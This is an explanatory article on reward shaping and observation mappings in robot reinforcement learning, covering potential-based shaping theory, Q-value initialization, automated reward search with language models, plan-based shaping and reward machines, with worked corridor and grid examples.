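# Automatic generation of shaped rewards and input mappings in robot reinforcement learning

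## What a learning robot is given: observations, rewards and a measure of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually comes to favour actions that bring more of it. Roboticists have used it to train walking machines, robot hands and racing drones, mostly in simulation, where a fall does no damage and thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once. Before training, someone has to decide what information the program receives and what earns it reward. Engineers usually make both choices by hand for each task, and automatic methods aim to take over this work. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, group these choices with other hand-made ones under the name "environment shaping", which they regard as the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning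 widely in robotics.

### One task, step by step

For example, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) has a robot arm follow a moving target in a physics simulator. The arm, a Franka Panda with seven joints, must keep its hand on a point that travels along a looping curve with a radius of ten centimetres.

At each discrete step, the simulator holds a *state*, which consists of all the positions, velocities and forces in the scene. The arm's *policy*, here a small neural network, receives an observation of that state and outputs an *action*, a command to the joints. The simulator then computes the next state, and a reward function computes a reward from the old state, the action and the new state. One complete attempt, an *episode*, lasts 500 steps. The arm succeeds if its hand is, on average, within two centimetres of the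 target.

Training tries to raise the *return*, the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Jaswal and colleagues used 0.97 for the arm, so a reward about 23 steps ahead counts for half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 100 steps ahead counts for roughly 5 per cent as much.

Most of the robot experiments train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This algorithm collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then makes actions more probable if they led to higher returns than expected and less probable if they led to lower ones. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update (20 per cent for the arm), because a large change based on one batch can ruin a working policy. According to Park and colleagues, practitioners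 often leave PPO's default settings alone and put their effort into the environment.

### Why a reward for success alone often teaches nothing

The simplest reward for the arm would be 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. This *sparse reward* measures exactly what the engineer wants, but it gives an untrained network almost no chance of earning a reward. Such a network moves the arm more or less at random, and random motion will practically never hold the hand within two centimetres of a moving point for 500 steps. Every episode then returns zero. PPO improves a policy by comparing returns, so when they are all equal it has no direction in which to improve, even over the full training budget of 15 million steps, or 30,000 episodes.

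A lucky success would be of limited help. With a discount of 0.97, a reward of 1 at the last step of a 500-step episode would be worth only about one four-millionth as much at the first step. The robot would also have to use that single number to judge all 500 actions, including those that got in the way. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) describes this difficulty, the temporal credit assignment problem, as perhaps the biggest in the field. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that, for robots, a signal at the end cannot distinguish an action that moved the task forward from one that changed nothing or undid earlier progress.

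Sparse rewards sometimes work. Jaswal and colleagues tried one with raw simulator observations on five tasks, and it worked only on the easiest. In that task, an agent on a nine-by-nine grid has 80 steps to pick up a particular object, so it could plausibly succeed by chance.

A *shaped reward* guides learning before the robot completes the task. Laud describes it as the task's native reward plus a shaping function, which scores every transition using something the designer already knows. For the arm, that could be a small reward at each step that grows as the hand gets closer to the target. Two failed episodes then earn different returns, and PPO can shift the policy towards the better one. Shaping shortens what Laud calls the *reward horizon*, the delay between taking an action and being able to estimate its true value, and a shorter horizon makes learning faster. On the arm, a shaped reward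 with four terms raised success to about 70 per cent, using the same raw observations with which the sparse reward had failed.

*Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2005) lists three drawbacks of shaping: it takes a lot of design effort, makes the agent less autonomous, and may change which behaviour is optimal. The last drawback worries people most.

### Where the word comes from

"Shaping" is a term from animal training. The trainer first rewards any movement in roughly the right direction, and once the animal makes it often, rewards only movements closer to the goal. B. F. Skinner had spent years studying rats that pressed levers while an apparatus delivered the food. *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) traces the switch to hand-controlled rewards to a day in 1943, when Skinner and two students in a Minneapolis flour mill taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a wooden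 ball down a miniature alley with its beak. The word first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals". A year later, he taught a Dalmatian to run up a wall within twenty minutes, using stripes on the wall to judge how high the next rewarded jump had to be.

Roboticists borrowed the idea in the 1990s. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots towards a predefined behaviour. They got their best results when the robot's control architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of that behaviour. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, built a computational model of successive approximation and ran it on a mobile robot.

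The closest precursor of today's shaped rewards is Mataric's *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), in which four wheeled robots had to learn to collect pucks and carry them home. Besides rewarding events such as picking up a puck, she used "progress estimators", functions that reward or penalize the robot according to its measurable progress towards a particular goal. A robot with a puck in its gripper was rewarded for getting nearer to home and penalized for moving away. She compared three schemes over twenty trials each. Robots with a single reward for bringing a puck home learned at most a third of the correct policy in fifteen minutes. With rewards for several subgoals they learned at least half, and with progress estimators added they learned at least two thirds. The single-reward robots also ran a different learning algorithm, so the rewards may not fully explain their poorer results.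 The other two schemes used the same algorithm, and the robots with progress estimators still learned more.

Konidaris and Barto, who call Mataric's functions "progress indicators", point out that "shaping" had by then acquired two relevant meanings. It could mean making a task harder in stages, or adding intermediate rewards to a task that stays the same. The second meaning concerns reward functions, and it differs from Skinner's practice. A trainer stops feeding the pigeon for just turning its head once it does so reliably, but a shaping term in a fixed reward function keeps rewarding the early steps throughout training, with no trainer there to notice if the learner is repeating those steps instead of completing the task.

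### The interface and the two loops

Besides the reward function, an engineer writes an *observation mapping*, a function that turns the raw state into the policy's inputs. For example, the mapping could pass the simulator's variables to the arm's policy unchanged, or it could compute the direction and distance from hand to target so that the network doesn't have to. The observation mapping φ and the reward function R together form the *interface*, which Jaswal and colleagues write as (φ, R). Changing the interface gives the arm a different learning problem, even though the simulated world's states, possible actions, physics and starting positions remain the same.

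The third ingredient, the *success measure* F, is separate from the interface and scores whole episodes to evaluate a trained policy. For the arm, it is the share of episodes in which the average error stays below two centimetres. F is easy to confuse with a sparse reward, which can contain exactly the same test. However, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward, whereas F is used only to assess the result.

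With these pieces in place, designing an interface becomes a pair of nested loops:

- Inner loop: hold (φ, R) fixed and train a policy π on it from scratch.
- Outer loop: compute F(π), change φ or R in the hope of raising it, and run the inner loop again.

Engineers have long run the outer loop themselves, training a policy, watching what it does, editing the reward and training again. Park and colleagues formalize this routine as an optimization problem in which the engineer's reflection is one of the functions. They require the outer loop to score policies in the original environment, without shaping, so an interface scores poorly if its policy does the task badly, even if that policy collects plenty of shaped reward. Judging a reward by how well agents do when they learn from it predates the language models that now write reward code. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*,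 Singh, Lewis and colleagues defined good reward functions as those that lead to evolutionary success across environments.

The outer loop requires a lot of training because each change to the interface needs at least one full training run. Training is also noisy, so the result of a single run can be misleading. Jaswal and colleagues trained three policies for each candidate interface, with 15 million steps per policy, and allowed 30 candidates, for a total of up to 1.35 billion steps for one task. This took six to seven hours in parallel simulation, but would take about five months on a physical arm running at 100 steps a second.

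### Four views on automating the work

Some researchers prefer to avoid the outer loop and derive the shaping from the task's structure. If the goal, the subgoals and their order are known, a program can work out how far along any state is and reward progress. One way to describe this structure is a reward machine, a finite-state model of the task whose transitions respond to events and give rewards. The approach is attractive largely because one form of shaping, known as potential-based shaping, is guaranteed not to alter the best policy, which Konidaris and Barto credit to a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and colleagues. But somebody has to supply the structure. Konidaris and Barto addressed this by letting an agent learn its shaping from easier versions of a task. Their agent steered a rod through a maze of obstacles, guided by signals from beacons. After practice in a single small maze, it needed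 significantly fewer steps to find the target in a much larger one.

Supporters of reward search keep the outer loop and automate it. In systems such as Eureka, the best known, a language model writes candidate reward functions as code. The system trains a policy on each and puts the best-scoring functions back into the prompt for the next round. The user only has to supply a task description and a success measure. Because the language model has learned about programming and robotics from its training data, its first candidates are far better than random programs, and the training runs expose those that only look sensible. The method does not guarantee what any particular reward will teach, and it needs enough computing power to train a great many policies, even though it discards most of them.

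Jaswal and colleagues think searching for rewards alone is incomplete, because it assumes the observations are already good enough. On a grid task that required an agent to place one object next to another, searching over rewards alone reached 19 per cent success, while searching over rewards and observation mappings together reached 99 per cent. A better reward helps little if the inputs hide the relations that matter. But a larger search space is harder to search. When Park and colleagues used Eureka to design the reward and observations for a four-legged robot, it did well on each separately but far worse on both at once.

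All of this assumes a simulator whose variables a program can read. A physical robot may have no variable for how far a cloth is folded, and Zhang and colleagues consider access to such quantities often unrealistic outside simulation and specially instrumented settings. They survey a fourth approach, in which a model judges progress from camera images, usually with the goal stated in words. Some of these models score a single image, others a stretch of video or a pair of images from before and after an action. This approach can be used where reward code cannot, but progress is hard to judge from an image because two nearly identical frames can belong to different stages of a task, depending on what the robot did before. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a reward may improve a policy without tracking progress faithfully, and that a model that judges progress accurately may still be unsuitable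 for controlling a robot in real time.

Researchers disagree about what holds robot learning back. Those who work on shaping and reward search see the lack of a reward signal as the bottleneck. Jaswal and colleagues argue that the bottleneck depends on the task, and that some policies fail because they lack usable inputs. For researchers who work from images, the first difficulty is measuring anything that a reward could be based on.

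They also differ over whether shaping changes the task, and how much that matters. For example, a robot might get a reward of 1 for pressing a button, which ends the episode, and a shaping reward of 0.1 for every step its finger spends close to the button. With a discount of 0.97, hovering there indefinitely yields a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.97), or about 3.3, so not pressing the button becomes the better policy. People who derive shaping from structure want a proof that this cannot happen, while people who search for rewards generally accept it in some candidates, as long as the success measure rejects them.

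A success measure may not be a sufficient check, because the outer loop can reject only what the measure detects. Jaswal and colleagues concede that their method becomes much harder to apply where no reliable measure exists. Even a reliable measure can be narrow. For example, the two-centimetre test would pass an arm that stays on target while shaking hard enough to wear out its joints.

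## Shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The example of a robot in a corridor shows why this guarantee is useful.

The robot stands three cells from its goal. At each step it can move one cell nearer, move one cell away or stay where it is. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going straight to the goal takes three steps and is worth 0.9² = 0.81. A policy that never reaches the goal is worth 0.

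Suppose an engineer now tries to get the robot to the goal sooner by adding a bonus of 1 for every step nearer and nothing for any other step. Going straight to the goal is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. Stepping nearer, then back, and repeating this forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26, so the robot gets more discounted reward by never arriving.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a learner that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In the first experiments, the learner was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not punished for driving away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The learner collected reward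 on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

Modern algorithms have the same problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents on a nine-by-nine grid. Each agent saw only a small patch of the grid and had to find the single opening in a wall or a strip of lava. When they rewarded agents for moving closer to the goal but did not penalize them for moving away, no agent learned the task in any of 20 training runs. The trained agents went in loops in nearly every episode.

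### Potentials and the telescoping sum

The remedy starts from a potential Φ, a number for each state that says how promising the state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. Moving to a much more promising state earns something, and moving back costs something. The theorem guarantees that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers Φ assigns.

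To see why, follow the robot through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. The minus term comes one step later, so discounting multiplies it by an extra factor of γ. The γ in the definition of F gives the plus term the same factor, which makes the cancellation exact.

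Two terms remain, γᵀΦ(s_T) and −Φ(s₀). The first goes to zero if the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, and it is zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. The second depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns stay the same.

If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, a step from three cells away to two earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and the step back earns −0.7. Stepping back and forth forever gives a discounted return of 3, and going straight to the goal gives 3.81. Shaping has raised both returns by 3, which is −Φ(s₀), so the gap between them is still 0.81, as in the unshaped task.

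The loop still earns shaping reward. Standing still forever also earns 0.3 a step, which again adds up to 3. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward under a potential. No policy can raise its return by looping, however, because all policies receive the same total shaping reward.

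The original theorem concerns policies that depend on the full state, which few robots can observe. But the sum of the shaping rewards telescopes along every path, however the robot chose its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the guarantee to policies that act on partial observations. An engineer can therefore change the observation mapping without proving again that the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

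### What "necessary" means in the converse

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary to guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged, but a bonus without this form can still be harmless in a particular task. For example, suppose the corridor bonus were 0.1 instead of 1, which also lacks the potential form. Stepping back and forth would be worth 0.53 and going straight to the goal 1.08, so the robot should still go to the goal.

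It is harmless only because the goal reward happens to be 1. With a goal reward of 0.1, the same bonus would make stepping back and forth worth 0.53 against 0.35 for reaching the goal. The converse says that every bonus without the potential form has a weakness of this sort: there is some combination of transitions and task rewards for which it makes a wrong policy optimal. Ng and colleagues accordingly claim necessity only where the designer makes no further assumptions about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also always safe, but it gives no guidance.)

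For one fixed and fully known task, the set of safe reward changes is much larger. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which changes preserve the optimal policies in that case. A new reward qualifies if every state can be assigned a value that the originally optimal actions achieve and all other actions fall short of. Checking this condition requires knowing the optimal actions, which are what training is meant to find.

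A bonus without the potential form may still leave the best policy unchanged, but somebody has to check this for the particular task. Most reward code that language models write lacks the potential form and so needs this check, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges about its own generated rewards.

### Shaping as a set of first guesses

The theorem describes the best policy but not how shaping affects learning on the way to it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) determined this effect precisely for Q-learning, a simpler algorithm than PPO. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, ·), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

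Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives potential-based shaping. The other receives no shaping, but every entry in its table starts out higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both make identical corrections to their tables. The correction for the shaped learner is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The unshaped learner's estimates already contain the potential of each state. In its update, the best estimate at s′ contributes γΦ(s′) and subtracting the old estimate at s contributes −Φ(s), which gives the same expression. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If the learners choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as almost all do, the two learners behave identically.

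A potential therefore works like a set of initial guesses about how good each state is, which experience then overwrites. This is why it can harm a learner of this kind temporarily but not permanently. The corridor potential amounts to starting with guesses of −3, −2 and −1 for states whose true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the robot tries standing still first, its estimate for that action moves from −3 towards 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7. This is higher than the estimates for the untried actions, which are still −3, so the robot keeps standing still until a random exploratory step takes it elsewhere. Wiewiora cites earlier work in which guesses below the true values could make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while guesses above them kept it polynomial in deterministic environments.

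Bahrpeyma restricts the equivalence to table-based Q-learning and closely related methods, so it does not automatically carry over to the neural networks that control robots. A network has no separate entry for each state, so adjusting its output for one state changes its output for others.

### What makes a potential speed up learning

The guarantee holds for any potential, even a bad one, which makes it attractive for automatic methods. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for example, gets its potentials from a model that interprets images, and that model's mistakes cannot change which policy is optimal. They can still slow learning, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that there is no limit to how much a bad potential can slow it.

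The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, meaning the return that the best policy would get from there. In the corridor these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with 0 at the goal. Every step towards the goal then has a total reward of exactly 0, including the last one, and every other step has a negative reward. For example, stepping back from two cells away to three has a total reward of −0.17. The robot can therefore tell a good action from a bad one immediately.

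Laud and Gerald DeJong looked for the shaping reward that makes this wait, the reward horizon, as short as possible. Their answer was the opportunity value, which is the gain from being in the new state instead of the old one. It always gives a horizon of one step and preserves the optimal policy. In experiments on a grid with random movements and on a two-legged walking mechanism, shorter horizons led to faster learning.

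Computing the opportunity value exactly requires having already solved the task, so designers approximate it. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, moves on a grid succeeded 80 per cent of the time and each step carried a penalty of 1. They reasoned that the agent would move about 0.8 cells closer to the goal per step, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. In another experiment, the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, and they estimated the remaining penalty from the number of flags still to collect. Computing potentials from a reward machine automates this kind of estimate.

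*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) builds shaped rewards into an algorithm that explores by seeking out unfamiliar states, and proves that particular choices of shaping reduce the amount of experience the algorithm needs. This is a stronger kind of result than the invariance theorem because it concerns the speed of learning, but it applies to that algorithm and not to PPO.

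Whether a potential helps can depend on how the designer measures distance. On the grid with the strip of lava, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared a potential based on straight-line distance with one based on the shortest walkable path. With the larger of two fields of view, agents trained on the shortest-path potential reached the goal in 93 per cent of final test episodes, compared with 76 per cent for agents without shaping and 61 per cent for those with the straight-line potential. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. The straight line often points at the lava, while the shortest path leads through the opening. The study used only small grids and ten runs per condition, but the same problem arises when a robot arm has to reach around an obstacle.

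### Scale and offset

Two potentials can rank states in the same order and still affect learning very differently. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, studied two adjustments that preserve this order: multiplying the potential by a constant (its scale) and adding a constant to it (its offset).

They looked at the first time a learner tries an action. If all estimates start at the same value Q₀, the estimate for the action goes up when its reward, including shaping, exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀, and goes down when it falls short. With Q₀ = 0, only the sign of the reward matters. A helpful potential should give a positive reward for steps towards the goal and for reaching it, and no positive reward for anything else. The corridor shows how easily a potential can fail this test, with d standing for the distance to the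 goal:

| Potential (0 at the goal) | Step from 3 cells away to 2 | Standing still at 2 | Step into the goal, with its reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −d | +1.2 | +0.2 | +2 |
| 3 − d | +0.9 | −0.1 | −1 |
| (3 − d)/3 | +0.3 | −0.03 | +0.33 |

The potential −d rewards the robot for standing still. Adding 3 fixes that, but it penalizes the step into the goal, because the robot loses a potential of 2 and gains a reward of only 1. Dividing by 3 as well gives all the rewards the right sign. In all three cases, going straight to the goal is worth 0.81 more than never arriving. For tasks like this one, Müller and Kudenko derive the rule that potentials should lie between 0 and the goal reward. They also give a formula for the offset when the initial estimates or the ordinary step rewards are not zero.

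Their experiments show how much the offset can matter. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, they used a potential that pointed perfectly towards the goal and started the Q-values at −1, 0 or 1. In each case, only the offset that matched the starting value led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. They also tested a neural network on two standard tasks. In balancing a pole on a cart, performance was close to zero with negative offsets. In driving an underpowered car out of a valley, only two of the offsets they tried solved the task reliably. The formula is only a rough guide for a neural network, because the network has no single starting value to match.

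Shaping can also penalize slow progress by robots that move smoothly. When the potential is positive, a step earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ. With a discount of 0.97 and a potential that climbs from 0 to 1, a robot arm halfway to its target has to raise the potential by more than 0.015 in a single step. If it moves more slowly, each step earns a small negative shaping reward even though the arm is getting closer. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential avoids this entirely. They recommend one that grows exponentially, for which the smallest properly rewarded improvement does not depend on how far the robot has already come.

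### Can any bonus become a potential?

Engineers often find it easier to say which actions they like than to rate states. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to take any bonus B and turn it into a potential automatically. The method trains a second value function, Φ(s, a), alongside the first, using −B as its reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies, on average,

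Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a). The difference in potentials reproduces the bonus.

Here Φ changes during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the invariance theorem still holds for changing potentials if each step subtracts the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and adds the one in force when it arrives. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with a bonus for moving right or down, towards the goal. Agents that received the bonus directly got worse over time as they learned to collect it by moving in circles, as in the bicycle example. Agents that received the converted bonus learned faster than agents with no bonus.

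This result is suspect because if the converted reward ends up equal to the bonus on average, the agent eventually faces the same misleading reward as before. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Anna Harutyunyan (2020), showed that the method can change the optimal policy. Its potential Φ depends on the action as well as the state, so the term left over from the telescoping sum differs between actions and can change which one the agent chooses. Starting Φ at zero does not prevent this, because Φ does not stay at zero.

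Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but good advice no longer sped up learning with this correction. They instead proposed a method that biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces this bias to zero. In their experiments, the agent learned faster with good advice and still found the optimal policy with misleading advice.

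### Where the guarantee stops

The proof holds only if the last potential in an episode is zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what can happen otherwise, using an agent that can end the episode in one of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Apart from a term common to both, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. For any discount factor γ above about 0.1, the best policy under shaping is therefore to enter the first state, even though its original reward is 0. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including where it runs out of time.

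This rule restores the guarantee but can make early training more dangerous. If the potential is negative in every non-terminal state, ending the episode in any way brings an immediate gain. In the corridor with potential −d, a robot would gain 3 by falling into a pit beside the starting cell. Falling in is still 0.81 worse over the long run than reaching the goal, but a robot that has never reached the goal cannot have learned this. Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw this effect on the grid with lava. With the larger view, agents without shaping died in 23 per cent of episodes during the first 500,000 steps, against 53 per cent for agents with the straight-line potential. Such deaths only waste time in a simulator, but they could destroy a physical robot.

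Time limits cause a similar problem. On a grid where every step gave a reward of −1, some of Müller and Kudenko's agents learned to return to whatever state they had been in when time ran out, because the jump to a potential of zero had produced a large shaping reward there. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the ordinary potential at the time limit. They estimate that this leaves an error of at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential after 324 steps.

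A deeper limitation is that the theorem compares policies by their full discounted return, but a learner may never find the best policy. On the grid with a wall and the smaller of the two views, all ten agents without shaping learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned it. In those three runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more total undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward for standing still, shown in the first row of the table, so they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. One possibility they mention is that the network that predicts returns could not infer the potential from such a small view, since the potential depended on the agent's position on the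 whole map.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the task's own reward is right. If the only reward is for passing the two-centimetre test, an arm that shakes on target gets as much reward as one that moves smoothly. Shaping by a potential adds the same amount to both, so it can't favour the smooth arm. To get smooth motion, the engineer has to add something like a penalty for jerky commands. Such a penalty is meant to change which policy is best, so it cannot have the potential form, and the theorem can't be used to decide how large it should be.

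## Computing shaping rewards from the structure of a task

The invariance theorem holds for every potential, so it doesn't help in choosing one. *RewardFlow* (2026), which computes step rewards for language-model agents, describes the source of the potential as "not prescribed by the shaping theorem". In the examples so far, an engineer who understood the task wrote the potential by hand, for instance as minus the distance to the goal. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, and a program can compute an approximation of it without solving the full task.

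### Solving a smaller version of the task

Suppose a mobile robot has to reach a charger in a building with thousands of possible positions. A program can treat each room as a single state and each doorway as an action, and solve this smaller task exactly. The usual method, value iteration, starts every state at a value of 0. It then repeatedly replaces each value with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value, until the values stop changing. Each position's potential is the value of its room. The robot still learns in the full building, but it earns extra reward for entering a room nearer the charger.

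The small task also has to reflect how long each move between rooms takes. If crossing a room takes about 20 steps and the discount is 0.99 per step, each room is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, times as much as the next one on the way. Entering the next room then earns a shaping reward of 0.17 times that room's potential. If the program counted a crossing as one step, the ratio would be 0.99 and entering the next room would earn no shaping reward.

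Marthi and Kaelbling (2007), in *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, learned shaped rewards from a given set of state abstractions, such as rooms, and temporal abstractions, such as "cross the room". Standard algorithms learned significantly faster with these rewards. They also considered agents with several parts that pursue different tasks at once, where dividing each step's reward among the parts can help. Finding a good division often required shaping the reward first.

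This approach still requires a person to choose the rooms. In *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ and Kudenko (2009) considered the case where nobody knows enough to define a potential, and had the agent learn one while it learned the task.

### Learning a potential on earlier tasks

An agent can also carry over a potential from tasks it has already solved. But values learned in one maze are tied to positions in that maze, so they can't be used directly in another. Konidaris and Barto solved this for their rod-steering agent by describing each state in two ways. The "problem-space" description, the rod's coordinates and angle, identifies every state within one maze. The "agent-space" description consists of the readings from five beacons at the rod's tip, which keep their meaning from maze to maze.

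After the agent learned the values in a small training maze, it fitted a function that predicted value from the five readings. In a new maze, it used this function to make its first estimate of the value of each state it had not yet visited. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this amounts to using the function as a potential.

In one set of mazes, a beacon stood on the target and the other four stood in random places, so the agent had to work out which signal mattered. In another set, three beacons stood to the left of, above and to the right of the target. That relationship is harder to learn, but the agents did better with it because the signals carried more information. A linear function worked about as well as a quadratic one. After finding the target quickly, agents with learned estimates took slightly longer to settle on a good route than agents with one of the two uniform starting values.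 Konidaris and Barto suggest that the slower agents first had to unlearn estimates that were too optimistic.

The method depends on the training tasks resembling the later ones. If a beacon marks the target in every training maze but stands in a dead end in the next maze, the agent will start by exploring there. Konidaris and Barto acknowledge that an unfortunate set of training tasks could make an agent perform worse than an untrained one, though they do not expect the difference to be large.

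### Following a plan

For many robot tasks, people know roughly what the steps are. STRIPS, a notation from classical planning, describes each action by its preconditions and effects. For example, "grasp" requires an empty hand and leaves an object in the hand. A planner chains these actions into a sequence that reaches the goal, and a program can then set each state's potential by how many steps of the plan the robot has completed. Grześ and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, found that this plan-based potential outperformed both a hand-written one and a basic version of the small-task method.

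*Learning from Less* (2025) uses a symbolic planner to pick the plan most likely to succeed, then gives the agent a fixed bonus for each step it completes. Skipping a step or doing steps out of order earns nothing. This bonus is not potential-based, so the invariance theorem does not cover it.

A plan can be more useful for shaping when the reward is not potential-based. In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) had a simulated robot push a box across a table to within 0.1 units of a goal position. The plan was a sequence of positions, written by hand for a noise-free model. The robot could not simply execute it, because a tenth of its movements were random. Schubert and colleagues scored each state by how close it was to the plan and how far along the plan it was. They compared using this score as a potential with giving it to the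 robot as a reward at every step.

Schubert and colleagues trained 40 agents with each method. When the score served as a direct reward, some agents reached the goal consistently after about 300 episodes. When it served as a potential, none did within 1,500 episodes, and neither did any agent without shaping. They explain that a learner whose policy is still poor may move to a good position and then wander off. A potential rewards it for approaching and penalizes it for leaving, so its estimates for the starting position don't reflect that the good position was worth visiting, as they would with a direct reward.

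The scale of the potential may explain part of the gap. Schubert and colleagues multiplied the score by 50 to get the potential, because this gave robust results in their trials. The potential therefore reached 25, although staying at the goal forever was worth only 10. Müller and Kudenko showed that potentials that are too large for the goal reward can penalize the right actions early in training.

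The direct reward has a weaker guarantee. The best policy still ends up at the goal and stays there, but it may take a different route. This can work because the episode continues at the goal, where the robot receives 1 per step, compared with at most 0.5 anywhere else. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 0.5 per step forever without reaching the goal is worth 5. Reaching the goal after t steps with no reward on the way is worth 10 × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹, which is more than 5 only if t is at most 7. On a longer route, the guarantee requires the reward to keep rising along the way, apart from short dips. If success ended the episode, as in the earlier example of the robot hovering near a button, never reaching the goal could be the better policy.

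### Reward machines

A plan is a single sequence, but many tasks have branches, loops or steps that the robot may do in any order. A reward machine is a finite-state model of the task that can represent all of these. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give each machine one initial state and possibly some terminal ones, and connect it to the world through a *labelling function*. After each time step, this function returns the events that have just occurred, such as "object grasped", and these events determine the machine's next state and the reward.

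For example, a reward machine for the task "grasp, carry, place" could have three stages and a terminal state:

- In the grasp stage, the hand is empty. The event "grasped" leads to the carry stage.
- In the carry stage, the robot holds the object. The event "over the target" leads to the place stage, and "dropped" leads back to the grasp stage.
- In the place stage, the robot holds the object over the target. The event "placed" pays a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and "dropped" again leads back to the grasp stage.

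A program computes the potentials by treating the machine itself as a small task, in which the agent can trigger any event, and running value iteration on it. The discount is 0.9, and the terminal state keeps a value of 0. The first pass gives the place stage a value of 1, since placing the object earns 1 immediately. The second pass gives the carry stage 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the third gives the grasp stage 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a fourth changes nothing.

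With these values as potentials, grasping the object earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, bringing it over the target earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and placing it earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Any step that doesn't advance the task earns a negative reward. For example, waiting in the grasp stage earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081, and dropping the object in the carry stage earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171.

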